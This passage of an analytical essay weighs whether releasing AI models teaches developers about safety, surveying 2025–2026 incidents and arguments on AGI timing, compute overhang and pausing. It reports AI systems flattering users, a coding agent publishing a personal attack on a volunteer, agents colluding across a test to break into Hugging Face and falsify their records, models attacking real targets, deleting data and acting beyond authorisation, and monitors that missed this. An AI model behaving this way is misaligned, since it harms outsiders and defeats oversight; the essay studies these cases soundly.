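Gans also warns that by the time a harm emerges, the prevailing design may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. He points to nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later civilian reactors. He therefore recommends funding research into alternative kinds of AI before anyone knows whether they will be needed, since learning that a technology is harmful is of limited use without a replacement.

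## Which failures did testing catch, and which appeared only in use?

If the learning argument is right, use should expose faults that testing misses. Nine episodes from 2025 and 2026 partly support this. ChatGPT's users exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. But most of the serious failures happened while a developer or an outside tester was running the model, and public access played no part in them.

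### Faults that reached the public

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update reached everyone by a Friday. OpenAI monitored its use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

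General release exposed this fault, though some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported before then that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), its automated tests looked good, and the small number of trial users seemed to like the update. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

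The trial is a problem for the learning argument because OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of real users, as a cautious developer should, and the result was misleading. People enjoy flattery, so asking users whether they liked the model could not reveal the problem. User feedback had probably also helped cause it. The update added a training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. This is close to Wentworth's worry about training on approval, except that here the fault grew large enough for people to notice.

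OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to give hands-on testers more weight, and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when a user trial went well. It published no measurements of sycophancy with these promises, so outsiders could not check how much sycophancy decreased. One later case, the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, supports the promise about blocking launches. OpenAI also learned that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and could not easily have discovered from its own staff.

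A stranger case came from public use of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. Anthropic (2026) called the incident a real-world warning sign in a study that looked for similar behaviour in simulations with models from six developers.

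Use by outsiders has also exposed deliberate misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an "Iran-nexus threat actor" who tried to use its model Claude to recommend targets among US naval forces, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The report doesn't mention any resulting attack. A developer probably learns from such a case who tries this and how they go about it. Developers already knew that models might help with weapons, and were testing for some such uses before release.

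Harm to ordinary users is harder to establish. In late September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. He accused OpenAI of harming Floridians with an unacceptably risky product, and also wanted the company to stop selling ChatGPT to children. The court had not ruled when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the motion on the blog thezvi at the end of that month. Mowshowitz, who did not know whether the case had merit, thought Uthmeier was conflating several complaints. Some commentators doubted that the case could succeed, given the US Constitution's protection of free speech. The harm is still only alleged, so it can't be counted among those that release is known to have caused.

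### A fault that appeared in internal use

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model, the same one that disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This model is the clearest example of use exposing what tests had missed. Earlier models tended to stop when they hit an obstacle, but this one kept trying, sometimes for hours, and some of what it tried was forbidden.

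In one case, OpenAI staff had the model work on a public contest in training small language models and told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat. It also published them on a public website. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the method. The leak was harmless and arguably helped the other contestants. Still, it happened while the model was in limited use under monitoring, and OpenAI could not undo it.

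OpenAI's tests had missed this partly because they suited shorter tasks. Its controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would approve. The company based its new tests on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that those they missed were low in severity, but it gave no catch rate. As of 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but the period is short and OpenAI was assessing its own fixes.

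### Tests that did the damage themselves

During the same weeks, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI called a highly persistent internal model. It is unclear whether this was the model that OpenAI had recently restored. OpenAI's post of 20 July does not mention the break-in. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another.

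The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. It found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Defects in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. Much of this effort was pointless because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had apparently never implemented.

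Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed this behaviour. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents also researched how to tamper with the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. The falsification is more worrying than its scale suggests, because learning from incidents depends on accurate records.

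OpenAI's containment failed after the break-in. Its own infrastructure was compromised, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after another agent got past its internet restrictions.

Two weeks after the break-in, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that several cases had come close to causing it.

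By these figures, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, about 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for Sol, about 3%. Neither rate is reliable, because some agents reused accounts and material left by earlier ones. The setting was also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out how capable the models were, and in some runs a mistake in the task made it look unsolvable.

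The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI was not alerted until 28 July, when it stopped everything within an hour. General security monitoring caught the behaviour, because the exercise had no monitoring of its own. AISI has since tightened internet access and started adding live monitoring. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that selected organisations already had access to Mythos 5 at the time. The test therefore exposed a serious fault in a model that some customers were already using.

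Researchers then replayed the task with different models, starting from a point shortly before the attack. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. AISI also edited the summary of events that the model received so that it made clear the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the attack rate. In September, AISI found that a model from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

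Anthropic's own tests had also done damage that nobody noticed at the time, in some cases for months. In four incidents, its models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during hacking exercises that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. One model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A search of about 141,000 transcripts uncovered three of the incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, in transcripts the first search had missed.

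Anthropic's first diagnosis was also too generous. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and added tests for it. In a recreated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would act against a real target. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

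### A release that testing stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra is the one case in which pre-release testing clearly caught the failures. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and would continue with a task without asking permission.

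Jain described a trade-off between staying within bounds and persevering when a task gets difficult, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persevering. Earlier in the year, the long-running model had also been persistent and overstepped its bounds. That experience may well have helped OpenAI recognise the problem this time, though this is a guess. The company hoped to train later models from the same base.

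### The cases side by side

| Case | Where the fault came to light | Harm by then | What changed | Did the change hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | General release, after some testers had doubts | Several days of flattery and bad encouragement for a very large public | Rollback; new tests; behaviour can block a launch | The rollback did; OpenAI later blocked a launch over behaviour |
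| Agent's attack on a matplotlib volunteer | Public use | A published personal attack | Anthropic ran simulations of similar behaviour | Unknown |
| Attempted naval targeting with Claude, disclosed September 2026 | Use by outsiders | An attempt, with no attack reported | Anthropic disrupted the activity | Unknown |
| Florida's motion against OpenAI, September 2026 | General release | Alleged, with no court finding | Nothing yet | Undecided in late September |
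| Long-running OpenAI model, 2026 | Internal deployment | Results published against instructions | Pause, new tests, more training, monitoring of whole tasks | Yes for several weeks, by OpenAI's account |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Capability testing at OpenAI | Break-in at an outside company | OpenAI let METR investigate and published a report of its own | Containment failed again after the break-in |
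| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Searches of old test records | Access to outside companies' systems; deleted records | New tests, monitoring and isolation | Partly: newer models did better in a simulation |
| AISI test, July 2026 | Outside testing of a model already in restricted release | None found | Tighter internet access and live monitoring | AISI was still working on its security in October |
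| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Pre-release testing | None | OpenAI cancelled the release | The model never came out |

The top four rows are the evidence for general release, and the GPT-4o case is the strongest. The effects of the model's flattery became clear only when people with their own worries and moods used it. Revealing the misuse also required real outsiders, though not necessarily the whole public.

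General release played no part in the discoveries in the other five rows. OpenAI wrote that its experience with the long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but that deployment was internal, so the experience doesn't show that the public should have had the model sooner. If OpenAI had released it straight to the public, the same faults would have appeared in many more places at once, and pausing it would have been much harder.

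Limiting access was not enough by itself, however. OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated, Anthropic kept transcripts that nobody had examined closely, and AISI had no live monitoring of its exercise. In all three cases, people outside the test became targets before anyone intervened. Limited use worked when somebody was watching and could stop it. The record supports that arrangement more than early release to everyone or unsupervised private testing.

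### What the record leaves out

Companies choose most of what the public learns about these failures. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates that METR would examine, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR stated that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again had affected some decisions during drafting. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, which would examine whether particular training runs had produced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedy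 would work.

This selection distorts the comparison between testing and use in both directions, and nobody knows which distortion is largest. If a developer catches a fault in testing and fixes it before release, it usually has no incident to announce, so the record understates what testing achieves. GPT-6.1 Astra became news only because OpenAI cancelled a planned release. The record also understates what goes wrong in use, because a person who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never tell anyone. Hacking exercises are probably over-represented, because they leave logs and their targets notice.

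The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's January incident would be missing from the table if the company had stopped after its first search. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The cluster of cases in the summer of 2026 may reflect more searching as well as more capable models.

There is no comparison group either. To measure what early release adds, a researcher would need to compare the faults and harm from two similar models, one released early and one held back for longer testing. No developer has done this. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out how much trouble it would have caused.

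### Predicting failures from real conversations

A better way to compare testing with use is to make a forecast before a release and check it afterwards. OpenAI has tried this with production evaluations, which are tests built from real users' conversations. Its researchers published a first post on the method in December 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues then tested it on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

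The researchers take a conversation with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same check to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

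For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, but they had improved the method after the release, so the forecasts were not made entirely in advance. One method they compared with the simulation was OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which are real messages that had caused trouble before. Across the releases, there were 13 cases in which both methods covered a kind of misbehaviour and its real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

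Predicting the actual rates for GPT-5.4 was harder. The other comparison was with a naive guess that each rate would be the same as the previous model's. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation came closer to the actual rate.

| Rival forecast | All categories | Rate changed by 1.5 times or more | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
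| No change from the previous model | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the naive guess of "no change" from the previous model, but it did not on their chosen measure of overall error (p = 0.66). The naive guess did well because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. The simulation is more useful when behaviour shifts, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

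The simulation's worst error concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations in the simulator. The rates still differed from the real ones, so the error came mostly from the simulator rather than from any change in what users asked. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulator, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

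Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new fault in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. Their automated audit found it when they simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect, so a fault that had appeared only after general release could have been caught beforehand. But this was a single, fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer ones.

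The method also helps with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic listed such behaviour as a risk in its stock-market filing, according to The Indian Express, along with the possibility that some capabilities become evident only after deployment. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

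Simulated testing can still miss rare faults. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of producing at least one example (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 50 times a week. General release is therefore very good at revealing rare faults, but only after users have experienced them.

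Developers still have to find failures after a release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT answered an ambiguous request with code that deleted all of a user's spreadsheet data. This method could find failures across a huge number of conversations without relying on user complaints. It would probably be worse at catching a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which pleased many people.

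These methods are the best support so far for the learning argument, because conversations with one model measurably improve the tests for the next. But they don't require releasing each new frontier model to the public quickly. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether outside researchers could do this work with public data. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from the WildChat data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

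Internal use can also supply the data. For coding agents, the researchers used about 120,000 work sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had another model imitate the files and services an agent would have encountered. Once that model had enough background material, a GPT-5.4 judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Old conversations contain only the situations people put older models in. Hundreds of agents could not find each other and coordinate in a chat between one person and one model, so replaying such chats would not have predicted the Hugging Face break-in.

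## Would reaching AGI sooner make the last stage slower?

Developers need time between AI systems to use what they learn from one to make the next safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that reaching AGI soon could provide that time when it matters most. Timelines can be short or long, and takeoff can be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the "safest quadrant" of the four combinations. By this argument, an early AGI would make coordination among developers easier. It would also leave less compute overhang, which is computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses to train the strongest models. Less overhang would mean a slower takeoff, with more time to solve safety problems by experiment and for society to adapt.

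This claim is about when to build AGI, not when to release it, so a developer could act on it without letting outsiders use its models.

Long timelines with a slow takeoff would give the world as much time during takeoff as short timelines with a slow takeoff, and more time before it. Defenders of Altman's position can accept that this would be better, but they argue that it is less likely, because the years of waiting would themselves make the takeoff faster. Their argument therefore requires that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, that reaching AGI early makes a slow takeoff more likely, and that time during takeoff is worth more than the time given up beforehand.

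### Why an early start might buy time later

Few people dispute that a slow takeoff is safer, other things equal. It gives governments and developers longer to react to each new system, and a model can better help align its successor when the successor is not much more capable. The main drawback is that more companies and countries have time to build powerful systems of their own. Short timelines make this less of a problem, since there may still be only a few leading developers when AGI arrives.

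The argument that coordination is easier early was based on the state of the industry in 2023, when only a handful of companies, all Western, were at the frontier. Most of them acknowledged that AI could be dangerous and supported safety research, and they needed so much computing power that everyone knew who they were. Waiting could weaken all these conditions, as profits attract new firms, employees leave to found rivals and training gets cheaper.

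By late 2026 the evidence on coordination was mixed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. Amodei also said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so an agreement that left out China could not gain much time.

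The claim that time is worth more during takeoff is easier to defend. Safety researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like, and regulators and the public can respond to them too. If a month during takeoff is worth several months now, it makes sense to give up some time now for more time then. The remaining question is whether reaching AGI sooner would actually lengthen takeoff, and the main reason to think so is compute overhang.

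### Compute overhang in numbers

As an illustration, suppose the compute available to developers doubles every year and they use all of it. Suppose also that AI enters a danger zone once the strongest models use twice as much compute as today's, and leaves it after 2.25 doublings, at about 4.8 times today's compute. Without a pause, developers enter the zone after 1 year and leave it after 2.25 years, so they spend 1.25 years inside.

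Suppose a government bans larger training runs for two years, while chip factories carry on as before. When the ban ends, the strongest models still use today's compute, but four times as much is available. If developers take half a year to catch up, supply will have reached 2.5 doublings by then, so their training compute has to grow by 5 doublings a year. They enter the danger zone 0.2 years after the ban ends and leave it 0.45 years after. The two-year pause delays the end of the zone by only 0.2 years and cuts the time inside it to 0.25 years, or three months.

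The result changes a lot if the ban also discourages chip production. Suppose chip supply grows at half its usual speed during the pause. Supply is then one doubling above today's level when the ban ends and 1.5 doublings above it when developers catch up. Developers climb at 3 doublings a year until they catch up and at the normal rate afterwards. The zone ends a year later than it would have without a pause and lasts about 0.92 years.

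| | Zone begins after | Zone ends after | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 year | 2.25 years | 1.25 years |
| Two-year pause, supply grows as usual | 2.2 years | 2.45 years | 0.25 years |
| Two-year pause, supply grows at half speed | 2.33 years | 3.25 years | 0.92 years |
| Two-year pause, supply stops growing | 3 years | 4.25 years | 1.25 years |

These rows also show how much more valuable time inside the zone must be than time before it for a pause to backfire. If supply grows as usual, the pause adds 1.2 years before the zone and removes 1 year inside it, so it does harm if a year inside is worth more than 1.2 years before it. If supply grows at half speed, the pause adds 1.33 years before the zone and removes only 0.33 years inside it, so it does harm only if a year inside is worth more than four years before it. If supply stops, the pause removes no time inside the zone.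 Someone who agrees with Altman about the value of time during takeoff could therefore still favour a pause, depending on what they expect chip makers to do.

Chip makers invest because they expect buyers. A ban on larger training runs would remove one reason to buy chips, but companies would still want them to run existing models for customers, so production would probably slow but not stop. A government could also limit production directly by slowing a few key plants, which might be easier than policing every programmer because chips depend on a long and fragile supply chain.

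The effect of a pause also depends on how it ends. If the rules allowed only one doubling a year after the ban, developers would spend the full 1.25 years in the zone, no matter how many chips had piled up. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested in May 2023 that leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. But the cap would have to hold while the unused chips made breaking it more and more profitable.

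Progress depends on algorithms as well as chips. Better algorithms get the same ability from less compute, and researchers need large experiments to find some of them. A pause that stopped those experiments would slow progress even if factories kept making chips. If hardware and algorithms each account for half of progress, and the pause stops only the algorithmic half, the half-speed row of the table applies. But some of the lost experiments would have taught developers about safety, so they would reach the danger zone knowing less than they otherwise would. And if algorithmic research continued quietly during the pause, its results would accumulate as the chips did.

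A more basic doubt is whether short timelines reduce overhang overall. They reduce the overhang from idle chips but may increase the overhang from unspent money. If AGI arrived very soon, developers could still spend far more on compute than they do now, and they could increase their spending sharply as soon as they realized what they had. On this view, the safest time for AGI to arrive, at least as far as overhang goes, is after spending has hit its limits and can rise only slowly.

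### What developers can choose

A company can try to reach AGI sooner, but it cannot ensure that a slow takeoff follows, because takeoff speed depends mostly on how the technology behaves. If AI improves explosively after some threshold regardless of how many chips exist, reaching that threshold sooner only leaves less time for safety work. Anyone who acts on Altman's argument is therefore betting that compute controls the speed of takeoff and that no such threshold exists.

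OpenAI's own conduct creates another problem. Altman argued in his 2023 post that AGI should come soon because there were not yet many chips. A year later, in February 2024, he was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip supply (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). Lovely objected in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that, by Altman's own reasoning, more compute makes the transition to AGI more dangerous.

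This spending has since gone beyond planning, with agreements linked to OpenAI totaling $1.4 trillion over eight years by December 2025, according to Exame's *Setor de IA assumiu dívidas de US$ 100 bi* (2025). OpenAI has also designed its own chip for running models. Friar, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, describes a cycle in which better models increase demand and use, which help the company improve its hardware and models. Releasing models adds to this cycle by bringing in revenue that pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

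Once a good enough AI researcher exists, the speed of takeoff depends on the total number of chips, not just idle ones, because a data centre that serves chatbot users can switch to running thousands of copies of that researcher. OpenAI could reply that chips in use are not an overhang, since nothing lies idle to cause a sudden jump if each new data centre immediately trains or runs the best available model. That is right only for training.

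Paul Christiano offers a better defence of early investment. In 2023 he answered the charge that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he had helped develop, had hastened AGI by making language models useful. He argued that holding the technique back would at best have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that change would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. His general view of takeoff supports a similar argument about chips. He expects no sharp jump at AGI, so systems slightly short of AGI should already be extremely valuable, and investors will buy chips for them well before AGI arrives. On this view, the chips get built anyway, and early investment spreads the growth over more years.

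This defence depends on progress being smooth. If systems just short of AGI are much less useful than AGI, most of the chips will be doing less important work when AGI arrives, and every extra chip will make the next stage faster. The argument also doesn't show that delay is worthless. Some of the time gained by holding back is lost when people catch up, but the half-speed row of the table shows that much of it can remain. How much remains is an empirical question, and Christiano's reasoning gives only the direction of the effect.

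### AI that speeds up AI research

All these arguments treat compute as the main control on the pace of progress. By 2026 there was evidence that the pace also depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build more capable AI, which then helps to build its own successor. This could end a slow takeoff even if the supply of chips grew steadily.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models and internal estimates of progress, and conducted about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would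 not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The central measurement was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. METR called that number very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People still directed the research, and AI mostly assisted them.

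This is a problem for the overhang argument, because a developer could use every chip as soon as it was available and still have a faster last stage. In the worked example, doubling the speed of progress cuts the time in the danger zone from 1.25 years to about 0.63, without any pause. Compute may still matter indirectly, since METR's statement covered only the compute used for training, and AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. That would be another reason to worry about the total stock of chips.

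METR was cautious about its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

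Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

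Other figures from Anthropic are more dramatic but less reliable. In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what the increase in code meant for research. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every mathematical model he tried showed that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his modelling. Even if he is right, a company whose researchers each get twice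 as much done will not necessarily progress twice as fast, because a shortage of computing power may hold them all back.

Developers' own accounts of their speed have not been a dependable warning. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR later found that the company's next public risk report, from August, "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A plan that relies on developers noticing when the slow phase is over needs better measurements of their speed.

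METR's study covered only Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has said it is "making strong progress" towards an AI model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This goal does not show how much faster the company works today.

Industry-wide measurements also give some support for acceleration, but they point to a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models were an advance in technique that had little to do with AI taking over research. The pace has probably risen for more than one reason, and the evidence that AI itself is now the main one comes largely from a single company.

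A doubling is still far from an explosion. Altman's argument depends on whether each faster generation makes the next one arrive sooner. Mowshowitz thinks it probably will, and quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Both forecasts extend a short, steep trend that may not continue. But the earlier forecasts that Mowshowitz cites were too low, including one by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

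### Amodei's case for slowing late

Altman hoped that an early start would bring a slow takeoff more or less by itself, but Amodei (2026) now argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers will have to slow it down on purpose. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

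Amodei nevertheless thinks a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one, would have made little sense. His question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 can do these things, and researchers can learn from them both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

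Altman starts from the same premise, that time is more useful when there are powerful systems to study. The 2026 incidents support it. Researchers replayed real attacks with different models and changed one detail at a time, which they could not have done with GPT-4. But Amodei overstates how little there was to do in 2023. Christiano had proposed studying deception in weak models a year earlier. A pause would also have given governments time to set up testing bodies and write rules, neither of which required a more dangerous model. It is fairer to say that a year in 2023 would have had some value, though less than a year now.

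A plan to slow down late also works only if the company that makes it follows through. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's 2023 plan to an oil company that doesn't regret its past, doesn't intend to stop drilling, and promises to behave superbly at some indefinite future point. He suggested that even a sincere company might keep waiting for final proof that it was time to slow down.

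Anthropic took a first step towards slowing down on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that it would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if safety progress was not good enough by then. WSOC-TV reported that he called the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He considered six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is small compared with the acceleration. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at twice its old speed would still make about 1.8 years of progress, at the old rate, in a year. Amodei himself estimates that an extra year or two would help.

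Amodei's case also assumes that developers can use the time well. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks very small. A year would help a great deal if alignment is mainly a matter of careful engineering on systems like today's, but if today's methods will fail on much stronger systems, spending a year perfecting them might do little except make developers more confident.

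### Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, if they care about the length and quality of their own lives. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without it everyone now alive will die of ageing or something else.

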